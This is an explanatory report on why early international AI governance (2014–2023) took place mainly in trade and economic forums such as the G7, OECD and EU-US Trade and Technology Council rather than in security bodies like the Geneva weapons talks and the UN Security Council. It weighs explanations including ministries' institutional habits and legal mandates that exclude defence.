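# Why early AI governance ran through trade and economic forums rather than security ones

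## Where governments discussed AI from 2014 to 2023

Between 2014 and 2023, governments discussed artificial intelligence in two sets of institutions that had little contact with each other. Diplomats, military officers and lawyers met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that can pick and attack targets without a person deciding. Ministers for industry, trade and communications took up nearly everything else, including privacy, bias, jobs, innovation and, by 2023, the safety of the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They met in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies; in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies; and, from 2021, in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

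Security bodies also discussed AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes the Geneva talks as probably the largest single negotiation on AI apart from the one over the European Union's AI Act. Members of the UN Security Council discussed emerging technologies, including AI, at an informal meeting hosted by China in 2021, and held a formal debate on AI in July 2023. Governments also treated the hardware as a security matter. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips, citing their military uses and American national security (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). This export control, a legal limit on selling or transferring goods or technology abroad, directly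 affected AI because developers train large models on such chips.

The AI that governments discussed in economic bodies was civilian. The choice of forum is hardest to explain for general-purpose models, because a system that can help a company with its accounts may also help someone plan a cyberattack. Yet governments used the G7 when they first agreed on common expectations for the firms that build such systems.

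### Some terms

In this report, an economic forum is a body whose mandate and attending ministries concern trade, industry or the digital economy. A security forum is one whose mandate concerns war, weapons or international peace, such as the Security Council, NATO or the Geneva weapons talks. Either kind can take up issues outside its main purpose. For example, the Trade and Technology Council, an economic forum by its name and most of its work, had one working group on export controls and another on screening foreign investment for security risks.

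A venue is the institution in which governments negotiate an issue, including its members, mandate and instruments (the kinds of text it can adopt). The choice of venue determines who takes part, which subjects they can discuss, and whether the result can be binding.

Most of what came out of the civilian talks was soft law, meaning agreed texts that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Tallberg and colleagues include guidelines, declarations, ethical principles and codes of conduct in this category, and contrast it with hard law, which consists of statutes and treaties. Soft law is weaker than a treaty, but it still matters. An OECD recommendation, for example, has no legal force, but it is a political commitment, and other governments expect those who sign up to do their best to carry it out.

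Political scientists call the resulting arrangement a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none in charge. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, set a stricter test, requiring at least three regimes with overlapping members whose interactions may cause problems. World trade is the usual contrast, since the World Trade Organization is its central institution. AI governance has many participants and no central institution. Using a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues count 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the complex "weak" because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They do not think this is always a fault,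 and argue that nobody should expect much coordination between UN talks on autonomous weapons and technical committees writing risk-management standards for businesses. It is harder to say whether the gap between weapons diplomats and the ministers discussing general models should also be tolerated.

### The weapons track

The weapons talks came first. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on lethal autonomous weapons, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to take up the subject. The treaty dates from the early 1980s and aims to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The first meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal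 Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A French ambassador chaired the informal meeting, and its mandate covered "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which excluded software with no weapon attached.

Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties to the convention replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which first met in 2017. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records what followed. The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, when the parties adopted the full set. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. In 2021 the group met for twenty days but could not agree on a substantive report. By 2023 its members had converged on the view that states must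 not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which comes close to restating the existing law of war.

That is a small result for more than sixty days of formal meetings. One reason is procedural. The convention's members can add protocols, each a binding agreement on a type of weapon, but they decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, votes by majority.

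Governments also cooperated on military AI outside Geneva. The Pentagon formed the AI Partnership for Defense with allies in September 2020, NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, and the United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in early 2023. These efforts dealt with how armed forces use AI and set no expectations for the companies that build general models.

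### The civilian track

The civilian track began in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, when the G7's ministers for information and communications technology met for the first time in about twenty years. The host, Japan's communications minister Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight principles for AI development, including that people should be able to control networks of AI systems and that developers should respect human dignity and privacy (The Japan Times, *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting*, 2016).

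Accounts differ on how much Takaichi's colleagues accepted. Tsuchiya (2018), in a presentation to a UN forum on the information society, describes the proposal as one for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" international framework and reports that the participating countries agreed to it. Takaichi herself, speaking after the first day, claimed only general support for further discussion. *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, the official summary from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records only that Japan proposed studying the social and economic effects of networked AI and linking that study to a discussion of possible principles. The official summary is the safer account to rely on, but in all three the idea was voluntary from the start.

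The attendance list shows which parts of government considered AI their responsibility. Germany, France, Italy and Canada sent officials from ministries of economy, industry or innovation. Japan sent its trade and industry minister alongside Takaichi, and Britain sent its minister for culture and the digital economy. The American delegate came from the State Department, but she was its under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment. No defence ministry is listed. The agenda included security, specifically cybersecurity and the criminal or terrorist use of digital networks, but AI came up in the session on innovation and growth. The OECD attended as an observer.

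On 22 May 2019 OECD ministers adopted the central text of the civilian track, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD had been working on AI since 2016, and its committee on the digital economy proposed the Recommendation. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. It sets out five principles for "trustworthy AI", a term the OECD and the EU use for AI that is lawful, fair, transparent, robust and accountable, and five recommendations for national policy, beginning with investment in research. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, counted 42 signatories, 36 of them OECD members. The signatories included the United States but not China. But a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD (2024) reported that by December 2023 all 38 of its members and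 eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to the original Recommendation.

From the beginning, the text included the principle that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle. But this principle appears alongside others, such as inclusive growth and accountability, and the document's stated aim is to foster innovation and trust.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence followed in 2020. It grew out of a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI. Cihon and colleagues recount that the proposal failed to win agreement at the G7 in 2019 and that negotiations then moved to the OECD. G7 science and technology ministers agreed to the launch in May 2020, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The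 partnership opened on 15 June with fourteen countries and the EU as founders, including India, Mexico and Singapore from outside the G7. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists four working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat.

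American and EU leaders launched the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh that September. It had ten working groups, and the record of that meeting, the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), shows that it treated AI separately from security. One annex covers export controls and discusses weapons proliferation, the military uses of emerging technology and the fusion of civilian and military research in "certain actors", a phrase that plainly refers to China. A separate annex covers AI. In it the United States and the EU promise to uphold the OECD recommendation, to discuss tools for measuring accuracy and reducing bias, and to study AI's effect on jobs. They also oppose social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. The AI annex mentions neither weapons nor chips. Because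 this division between security and economics existed within a single forum, it is hard to explain by the choice of forum alone.

In 2023 the G7 returned to AI through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its presidency. The process covered advanced AI, the G7's term for the most capable general models and generative systems. It produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing such systems, which JD Supra's *AI Watch* lists as parts of one policy framework. Roberts and colleagues note that the process drew on earlier work by the OECD and the Global Partnership, so the work from Takamatsu to Hiroshima was fairly continuous.

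The track still had influence in 2026. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion among officials and experts, some of whom saw the OECD principles as among the closest things to a universal reference point. They also cited the reporting framework that grew out of Hiroshima. The field as a whole remained fragmented.

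### Where the tracks met, and what fell outside both

The two tracks came closest on 18 July 2023, when Britain held the Security Council's first formal debate on AI. It was a rare case of a security forum considering the safety of general models. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told members that both military and non-military uses could have very serious consequences for peace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments needed ways to test powerful systems for dangerous abilities, such as understanding biology well enough to help make a biological weapon.

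Several members of the UN Security Council were uneasy about discussing AI there. In the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Russia's delegate called the choice of chamber "not obvious" and warned against duplicating the work of specialised groups. Brazil's delegate noted that AI had developed mostly as a civilian technology, asked members not to "overly securitize the topic" (treat it chiefly as a threat), and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly. China's delegate wanted cooperation under the United Nations and criticised "exclusive small clubs" of developed countries. The Council adopted no resolution on AI that year.

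Some important work fits neither track. All 193 countries then in UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published a draft of a binding AI treaty in December 2023. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes Britain's plan, announced that June, for a first major summit on AI safety. The summit met at Bletchley Park in November, with China attending. These cases are evidence that economic forums were not the only places where governments discussed civilian AI, though UNESCO's text is also soft law and the other two cases came only at the end of the period.

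The table sets out the main bodies as they stood in 2023.

| Body | Members | China and Russia? | Who attends | What it can issue | Can it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 digital ministers | Seven countries, plus the EU | Neither | Economy, industry and communications ministries | Declarations, principles, codes of conduct | No |
| OECD | 38 countries; the EU takes part | Neither | Digital and economic officials; ministers once a year | Non-binding recommendations; decisions that bind members | No penalties; a committee reports on progress |
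| Global Partnership on AI | 15 founders, later more | Neither | Digital, science and industry ministries, with outside experts | Reports and research projects | No |
| Trade and Technology Council | United States and EU | Neither | US State and Commerce departments and Trade Representative; European Commission | Joint statements | No; each side keeps its own rules |
| UNESCO | 194 countries | Both | Education, science and culture ministries | Recommendations; treaties | No penalties for ignoring a recommendation |
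| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | More than 120 countries | Both | Foreign and defence ministries | Guiding principles; binding protocols, by consensus | Protocols bind states that join; no inspectors |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five permanent | Both, with vetoes | Foreign ministries | Resolutions, some binding on all UN members | Yes, by sanctions or force |

Every economic forum in the table excludes China and Russia, and both security forums include them. The security forums also have stronger instruments, at least on paper, but the Security Council used none of its powers on AI in these years, and the weapons convention added no protocol on it. Economic forums are not always limited to weak instruments. The OECD can adopt binding decisions, but its ministers chose a nonbinding recommendation.

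Researchers have studied where governments discussed AI much more than why they chose those forums. Tallberg and colleagues observed that research on global AI governance had mostly described institutions and done little to explain them, and no study has yet tested the explanations for the choice of economic forums against one another. Four are worth examining. The simplest is that digital and economic ministries took up AI early and brought it to the bodies where they already met. The second is that governments had kept defence and national security out of the economic bodies' legal mandates and had given the weapons talks a mandate too narrow for civilian software. The third is that governments chose clubs of like-minded members so they could write the first rules without China and Russia. The fourth is that, until about 2023, most officials saw civilian AI as a question of growth, rights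 and trust, and so had no reason to take it to a security forum.

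## First explanation: digital ministries used the bodies they already had

The simplest explanation is that no government deliberately chose a forum for civilian AI, because the subject grew out of networks and industries that communications and economy ministries already oversaw. This explanation rests mostly on an interpretation of official documents. The closest published argument is a 2021 mapping of AI governance by the researcher Lewin Schmitt, who found that governments and international organisations tended to handle AI through existing institutions.

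### From a Tokyo study group to the G7

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had been working on AI for more than a year before the Takamatsu meeting. *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), a law-journal article, traces the work to a study group that began in early 2015. Its twelve members were engineers, economists and industry representatives, and none were lawyers. A larger advisory group followed and was asked to look ahead to the 2040s. According to the ministry, it had 37 members under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo. It first met on 2 February 2016 and published an interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the G7 ministers arrived.

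Takaichi brought to Takamatsu a one-page document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. Its eight principles were transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. All of them concern AI connected to a network, which is how a telecommunications ministry would come across the technology. The document also proposes that governments start work on an international guideline, "referring OECD guidelines governing privacy, security, and so on". Japan was asking the G7 for a kind of document that the OECD already produced. The ministry seems to have had the OECD in mind before the meeting, since The Japan Times reported earlier that April that Takaichi would call for deeper discussions involving bodies such as the OECD.

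The OECD's observer at Takamatsu was Andrew Wyckoff, its director for science, technology and innovation. Three years later, in *AI at the OECD*, a set of slides on the new principles, Wyckoff (2019) began the organisation's chronology of AI work with the Takamatsu meeting. A later OECD timeline starts with the organisation's Technology Foresight Forum, held in November, seven months after Takamatsu. The starting point affects the explanation, because in Wyckoff's version a government brought AI to the OECD, while in the later one the OECD's staff seem to have found the subject themselves.

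Japan spent the following year preparing a text for the OECD to discuss. In January 2017, its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued a timetable that included this drafting work and a forum it planned to host jointly with the OECD. The ministry's advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published the result on 28 July 2017 as *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. The preface presents the guidelines as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD and, like the Takamatsu proposal, as voluntary. The drafters made them voluntary because they thought it wrong to treat common guidelines as a step towards regulation while AI technologies were still developing, and because they wanted to avoid overburdening developers. They kept the eight Takamatsu principles and added a ninth, collaboration, which asks developers to consider whether their systems can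 connect and work with others. For security and privacy, they referred developers to the OECD's existing guidelines.

The G7's ministers for communications and industry returned to AI in Turin in September 2017. Tsuchiya, an official of the Japanese ministry, quotes their declaration, which describes a "human-centric" AI that drives innovation and growth in the digital economy. An annex credits the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. On 26 and 27 October, the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a joint conference on AI in Paris.

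### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD already had a committee for digital policy. OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) dates it to a resolution of 1 April 1982 that set up a Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. By the time it took up AI, it was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy. According to the OECD, the committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group to develop principles to encourage trust in and adoption of AI, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019.

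Wonki Min, vice-minister at South Korea's science and communications ministry, chaired both the committee and the expert group. According to OpenGov Asia's report on the ministry's announcement, South Korea expected to play an important role in the new standards, which would not be legally binding but which people should follow as "a matter of social responsibility".

The OECD lists 55 members, 33 of whom represented a national delegation or the European Commission. Most of the officials among those 33 worked on the economy, industry, science or communications. The Americans came from the State Department's office for communications policy, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. Germany's member came from its labour ministry. The list includes no defence ministry. The other members came from companies such as IBM and Microsoft, trade unions, privacy groups, universities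 and AI laboratories. One was Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who later addressed the Security Council's 2023 debate.

Two features of the list help to test whether the chain was continuous. Sudoh, who had led the Japanese advisory group before Takamatsu, was a member for Japan, so at least one person worked on the subject at both the Tokyo and OECD stages. The group also included people from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which were not OECD members, but no one from China. Russia's official came from the OECD unit of its economic development ministry.

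The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May at their annual Council meeting, whose theme that year was the digital transition (OECD, 2019).

The OECD's work had taken a year. By then, diplomats in Geneva had spent five years on autonomous weapons and had produced a short list of guiding principles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Geneva talks, because governments could adopt the OECD text without giving up a weapon or taking on a legal duty. But it suggests why a digital minister who wanted a result within one term of office would choose the OECD.

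Japan, which had hosted the G7 in 2016, held the presidency of the G20 in 2019. By 11 June, when Wyckoff presented his slides, the G20's ministers for trade and the digital economy had committed to a human-centred approach, guided by "G20 AI Principles" that drew on the OECD's. Leaders welcomed these principles at Osaka later that month. Informa Connect describes the ministers as endorsing the OECD text itself, but the separate label let governments outside the OECD accept the substance without signing an OECD instrument. China and Russia did so, and neither had adhered to the Recommendation itself by December 2023, according to the OECD.

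The OECD and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote most of these chronologies, and both had reason to trace a successful text back to their own early work. The ministry still describes the history as a line from Takamatsu to the OECD and the G20. However, the 2016 handout and the 2017 draft predate the OECD's principles, so their references to the OECD cannot be hindsight. They are the best evidence for this explanation, but they do not show whether officials considered other forums and rejected them.

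### What the OECD had ready

The OECD had a large staff that could study AI before ministers had to take a position on it. JIPDEC (2021), a Japanese digital policy institute, puts the number of experts there at more than 2,000. From 2016 the OECD surveyed the technology, its economic and social effects, and what governments were doing about it. It published a long report, *AI in Society*, in June 2019 and later put a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries online. The OECD relies mainly on this evidence when it makes the case for its own role.

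A secretariat of this kind was valuable because few ministries had their own specialists. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study of Japan's AI policy, Ichikawa (2025) finds that only the communications and economy ministries had any expertise in AI, and that theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which draws up strategies for the whole government, relied on staff on short transfers, mostly from those two ministries. If other governments were in a similar position, their defence and foreign ministries would have had little to contribute on civilian AI in 2016, even if asked. Ichikawa writes only about Japan, though, and this may not hold for the United States, with its large defence research agencies.

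The OECD also had a series of texts to which it could add a new one. JIPDEC lists the digital committee's main products: a recommendation on privacy in 2013, revised security guidelines in 2015, consumer protection in electronic commerce in 2016, AI in 2019 and consumer product safety in 2020. Governments agree on texts like these and then apply them through their own laws and agencies. The earlier texts also shortened the work on AI. According to the OECD, the AI Recommendation complements existing OECD standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct, so it concentrates on questions specific to AI.

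The ministries also didn't have to create a new institution. The expert group was informal, and the OECD set up its first official working party on AI governance only in March 2022, nearly three years after ministers had adopted the principles. Until then, the digital committee did the work, chaired by officials from the kind of ministry that had raised the subject. JIPDEC reports that by 2021 the chair was an official of Japan's communications ministry.

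### Schmitt's map

Schmitt's study tests part of this account against a wider set of cases. It classifies the main international AI initiatives by whether states or other actors drove them, and by whether they worked through an existing institution or created a new one. Schmitt counts international organisations whose staff act with some independence among the other actors.

| | Existing institution | New institution |
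|---|---|---|
| States drove it | G7; G20; Geneva weapons talks; Council of Europe | Global Partnership on AI; AI Partnership for Defense |
| Others drove it | United Nations; European Commission; OECD; international standards bodies | Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded |

Eight of the eleven entries used institutions that already existed. Schmitt concluded that an emerging regime, though still fragmented and with several centres, gravitated around the OECD. The G7 and the G20 used the OECD as a reference point, and the Global Partnership placed its secretariat there. Schmitt attributed the OECD's influence to its standing as a source of knowledge and its ability to set norms.

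The finding supports the explanation less strongly than it first appears to. Schmitt chose the cases as the most important ones and did not claim to cover everything. The study offers two possible reasons for the pattern: governments may have been wary of creating new bodies, or people may have tried to create many that failed and so do not appear on the map. The grid can't distinguish between these reasons.

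A larger difficulty is that the diplomats who discussed autonomous weapons also used an institution they already had. A preference for existing institutions therefore explains why governments created few new ones, but not why they took general-purpose AI to an economic forum when existing security forums were also available. Explaining that choice depends on who took up the subject first, and so on the Japanese documents.

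Those documents also cast some doubt on the OECD's place in Schmitt's grid, which treats the organisation's AI work as not led by states. A Japanese ministry wrote a draft for the OECD to discuss, hosted a conference with it and sent people to its expert group. The OECD's staff were energetic, but at least one government was also pushing the work forward.

Ministerial habit is also a better explanation for the start in 2016 than for the decision to carry on. In June 2018 the G7's heads of government took up AI themselves at Charlevoix, in Canada, and made twelve commitments on subjects such as growth, trust and inclusion. They also direct defence and foreign ministries, so they had the authority to move AI elsewhere, but they left it with ministers for innovation and the digital economy.

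### The International Telecommunication Union was also in the room

The two observers at Takamatsu were the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU sent its secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, according to the attendance list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Public Knowledge traces the agency to 1865, when governments created it to manage telegraph traffic across borders, and reports that its members increasingly treat it as the technology policy branch of the UN system. *Recap of the 2018 ITU Plenipotentiary* (Dickinson, 2018) reports that most delegates to the agency's main conference come from communications or telecommunications ministries. From 2017 the ITU helped to organise a yearly summit on uses of AI for social good.

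The fact that digital ministries already met at the OECD does not fully explain why it got the AI work. They also met at the ITU, which on that basis had as good a claim, and arguably a better one, since Japan's principles were about AI on networks.

Some governments did try to give the ITU a larger role. Its members set its agenda at a plenipotentiary conference every four years, and the 2018 conference, held in Dubai from 29 October to 16 November while the OECD's expert group was meeting, considered a proposal for a resolution on AI. *ITU PP-18*, a day-by-day account by staff of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, reports that the AI talks were good-natured at first. On the sixth day Sweden argued that AI was outside the ITU's scope because it was a technology that relied on telecommunications platforms, rather than a platform or service itself. By the ninth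 day the main sticking point was the word "regulatory". European and American delegations had argued that it was too early to give the ITU any mandate to set AI standards, but the ITU's secretariat then confirmed that its study groups were already working on them.

The resolution failed on the final day. RIPE Labs' *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018), published by the registry that distributes internet addresses in Europe, reports that members could not agree on whether to exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies" from the ITU's work. ICANN describes the conference as a whole as having Europe, the Americas and Australasia on one side and the Arab states, Africa and, in part, China and Russia on the other. ICANN and the registry are not neutral, since both would lose influence if the ITU took a larger role in the internet, and RIPE Labs called the largely unchanged outcome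 the best it could have hoped for. But Dickinson, an independent consultant, describes the AI talks similarly. Many developed countries feared that the ITU would stray beyond its purpose, duplicate work under way elsewhere and enter fields it did not understand. Developing countries wanted its advice because companies in rich countries made most of the new applications. They trusted the ITU and did not believe that rich countries had their interests at heart.

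A defender of the explanation can reply that the dispute came too late to affect the choice of forum. Takaichi's ministry named the OECD's guidelines as its reference in April 2016, two and a half years before the Dubai conference. The ministry wanted broad principles for developers, and the OECD had already written such principles on privacy and security. The ITU's central task, as Dickinson describes it, is to make sure that telecommunications systems work and that everyone can connect. On this view, digital ministries belonged to several bodies and picked the one that usually produced the kind of text they wanted.

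This reply explains Japan's first step well, but it is weaker on why the other G7 governments accepted that step so easily. The argument over the ITU's role in the internet was already more than a decade old in 2018, according to RIPE Labs, and ICANN recalls that a treaty conference on telecommunications failed in 2012. Communications officials from G7 countries would have known this history when they met at Takamatsu. It probably made the OECD seem the natural choice, since Arab and African governments had no vote there and China and Russia were not members. This is an inference, as no document from 2016 gives it as a reason.

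Japan also seems to have acted less out of habit than it first appears. Ichikawa argues that Japan has used the G7 and the OECD deliberately. It has tried to get governments to agree on core principles that allow different national systems to work together, because it cannot set standards through the weight of its companies, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the European Union does. As the only Asian member of the G7, it could also present itself as relatively neutral. If this is right, Japan took AI to familiar institutions partly because it had more influence there than elsewhere.

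The ITU did get a resolution on AI four years later, and its wording suggests how far the OECD's early start had settled the matter. Members adopted *Resolution 214* (2022) in Bucharest. It limits the agency to AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" and notes that other organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership, are already developing guidelines and principles. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* judged that the resolution would leave the ITU's mandate as it was. According to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), 179 member states agreed on a somewhat fuller role at the next plenipotentiary conference, in Doha in November 2026. The ITU is to support international AI standards and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from the technology. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year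 Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's part in governing the internet was still in dispute before the delegates arrived.

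## Second explanation: legal mandates kept security apart

The second explanation is that governments had divided the work by law long before anyone proposed principles for AI. Digital ministries could take AI to the bodies they knew, but those bodies had legal limits. Treaties kept defence and national security out of the European institutions that deal with markets and rights, and the mandate of the weapons talks in Geneva covered only weapons.

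This explanation rests mostly on a reading of treaties and mandates. The closest published account is an article by Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China, in the first issue (2026) of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Xu traces separate military and non-military AI talks within the United Nations, but describes the division more than explains it.

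A national security exemption is a clause that keeps defence or national security outside a law or an institution's remit. The clearest examples are European, and they matter beyond Europe because the EU took part in the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership and the Trade and Technology Council.

### What the European Commission could negotiate

The EU has only the powers that its members have given it, and under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Under Article 17, the European Commission, the EU's executive, represents the EU abroad in most matters. In foreign and security policy, a separate official, the High Representative, speaks for the EU, and member governments must normally agree unanimously on its position. The EU cannot pass laws in that area, and its court has almost no jurisdiction over it.

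In trade, by contrast, the members gave the EU exclusive power over policy, so the Commission negotiates for all of them. The EU can gain a similar power over product rules. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets it harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. Once it has common rules, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that might affect them.

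The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It concerns the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, which commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. The Commission argues that the treaty covers much the same ground as the EU's AI Act, which already harmonises the rules for selling and using AI systems. It concludes that the EU should join this human rights treaty under Article 114, a power over the single market.

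The European Union (2024) had built the AI Act on the same article, together with one on personal data, with the stated purpose "to improve the functioning of the internal market". Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". In Recital 24, one of the Act's numbered introductory notes, the legislators justified the military exclusion by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and the separate rules for defence policy. They called public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

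The Commission therefore had a strong reason to prefer economic forums, whatever its officials thought about the risks. They could discuss AI standards with the Americans on their own authority, but an agreement about AI on the battlefield would have needed a different spokesperson and the consent of every member government.

But the EU has often worked around this division. It regulates exports of goods with both civilian and military uses as part of its trade policy, so the Commission could discuss export controls at the Trade and Technology Council. It also funds military research through the European Defence Fund, under its powers over industry and research. In both cases, governments wanted to act together on a security matter and used the EU's economic powers to do so.

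The exemption in the AI Act also seems to be wider than the treaty required. According to Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the EU's court ruled in 2020 that governments could use the national security exception only for what they do themselves, without involving private firms. In 2021 member states tried to get broader wording into a proposed law on electronic privacy. They got almost the same wording into the AI Act in the last stage of negotiations, so the exemption applies whether a public body or a company does the work. Vogiatzoglou says this arguably conflicts with the court's rulings. If so, Article 4(2) cannot have required this wording.

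The word "exclusively" also limits how much the exemption can explain. As Vogiatzoglou points out, a system that a national security agency uses must still comply with the Act if police forces use it too. A general-purpose model with millions of civilian users therefore stays under the Act, even if it is also useful to spy agencies. The legislators listed help in making chemical or biological weapons among the risks that the largest models may pose, and EU law did not require anyone to treat those risks as a matter for defence ministries.

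### The Council of Europe's defence clause

The Council of Europe has the plainest legal bar. Under its founding statute (1949), questions of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the organisation. According to Forde (2021), in *Council of Europe at 72*, governments' reasons for the clause included settling which of the new post-war institutions did what, leaving military power with the new alliances, and reassuring neutral countries that did not want to join one. The member governments' ministers applied the clause as early as 1950. When Winston Churchill asked the organisation's assembly to support a European army, they replied that defence was outside its remit.

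The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows how the second explanation is supposed to work. The Council's statute excludes national defence, which governments had assigned to other bodies for reasons unrelated to AI. More than seventy years later, the treaty's drafters took their own exclusion of national defence directly from the statute, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven states from outside Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, joined the negotiations. The statute did not bind them, but they accepted its limit by negotiating there.

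Governments also need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests. The negotiating governments added this exemption themselves, as the organisation's statute excludes only defence from its mandate. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify, because the organisation's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has no such exclusion. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a blanket exemption, and counts it as the first of three that negotiators introduced in the final text, with the others covering defence and some research. "Blanket" is a little strong. According to the explanatory report, governments must still follow international law in these activities, and the treaty still covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of a system that also serves national security.

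Even the defence clause has not kept the Council of Europe from dealing with war. Forde calls the clause's legitimate scope "exceptionally narrow" and gives examples of the organisation's work on human rights in conflicts, including an inquiry by its secretary general into Chechnya in 1999. On that reading, the statute would not have stopped members from discussing how military AI affects the rights of civilians, though they might have failed to agree.

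### What the security bodies did with their share

The parties to the weapons convention took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Xu points out that they placed the subject within arms control rather than treating it as a general question of technology and ethics. Every later argument was therefore about how to balance military need against humanitarian limits. Attendance still grew between 2014 and 2016, from 87 to 94 states and from 28 to 53 non-governmental participants.

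When the formal expert group met in 2017, its chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, said this was not the start of negotiations. Positions had hardened by the following April. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted a binding treaty. The United States argued that smarter weapons could spare civilians and that existing law applied to them. Russia wanted a flexible definition that would not hold back research, including on peaceful robots. China proposed a definition covering only weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban based on that definition would restrict them little.

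Some of these governments were also protecting their civilian industries. In 2018 China stressed the uses of AI in economic development and cautioned against hindering the technology. One of the eleven guiding principles the group agreed on in 2019 was that measures under the convention should not hamper progress in autonomous technology or its peaceful use. The security forum's mandate already excluded civilian AI, but the principle is evidence that its members also wanted to keep arms control away from it.

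The convention's consensus rule has kept its members from agreeing even on weapons, which made any wider mandate unlikely. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Delegates spent the last night of the seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, weakening that proposal. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

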